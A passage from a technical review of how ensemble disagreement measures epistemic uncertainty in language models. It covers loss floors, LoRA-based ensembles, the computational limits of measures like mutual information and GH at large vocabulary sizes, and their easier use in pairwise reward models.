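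Kirsch's experiments raised the worry that such a fall reflects model size rather than knowledge. Language models allow a partial check, because researchers can estimate the lowest loss that any model could reach on a text. Subtracting this floor from a model's loss estimates how much it has left to learn. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the part that pooling recovers *visible* and the rest, such as errors that all members share, *invisible*. The invisible part fell faster with model size than the visible part, with exponents of 0.17 to 0.33, so disagreement captured a growing share of what larger models had left to learn. The size of that share depends on the floor, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put at 0.317 nats per byte (range 0.260 to 0.334).

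Disagreement was higher on chess games, chemical formulas, music notation and computer-checkable proofs than on ordinary web text, as it should be on less familiar material. But in the character-level models, it changed little once the training text exceeded about 25 bytes per parameter. A measure of what a model could still learn from more data should keep falling as long as more data helps.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the members' disagreement for each context with the KL divergence from a reference model to the members. This comes closer to testing for missing knowledge than OOD detection does, but it works only to the extent that the reference model is nearer to the truth than the members are and doesn't share their errors.

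Training several large models takes a lot of compute, so many ensembles share most of their weights. According to *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), a deep ensemble of eight needs 700% more parameters than one model, eight *LoRA adapters* (small trainable additions to a frozen model) need 10.3% more, and the paper's own method needs 1.0% more. The paper also reports that MI was low on familiar inputs and rose sharply on shifted ones. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) also uses LoRA adapters on one frozen model, computing MI at every token. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models disagree less the longer they train together before separating, so MI from adapters probably misses much of the disagreement between independently trained models.

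None of these studies used GH, and the size of the vocabulary explains why. With 50,000 tokens, the measures behave as follows:

| Measure | Effect of 50,000 classes |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | Easy to compute, but at most 1 bit for two members and 2.32 bits for five, while entropy can reach 15.6 bits |
| Label-wise variance | Easy to compute, but a few probable tokens determine almost all of it |
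| Wasserstein distance, MMI and half the diameter (hull) | Feasible with few members, and still between 0 and 1 |
| GH | Impossible to compute exactly by going through all $2^{50{,}000}$ sets of tokens |
| Entropy difference | Feasible for the hull with an iterative search; the lowest entropy is hard to find for the interval set |
| Volume | Always zero for the hull of any realistic ensemble |

The shortcuts for computing GH, merging classes and using the easily computed upper limit, are much less useful at this scale. Manchingal and colleagues reduce the computation by calculating lower probabilities only for a fixed number of class sets, which they choose by clustering, but the result then depends on which sets are chosen.

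All these scores also treat every pair of tokens as equally different. If one model continues a sentence with "big" and another with "large", their measured disagreement is the same as if the second had written "small". A user computing half the diameter could replace total variation with a distance that puts synonyms close together.

The measures are easier to compute for reward models, which rate a language model's answers, when these models learn from people's choices between two answers. Each ensemble member then gives a probability that the first answer is better, so there are only two classes and even GH takes almost no computation.
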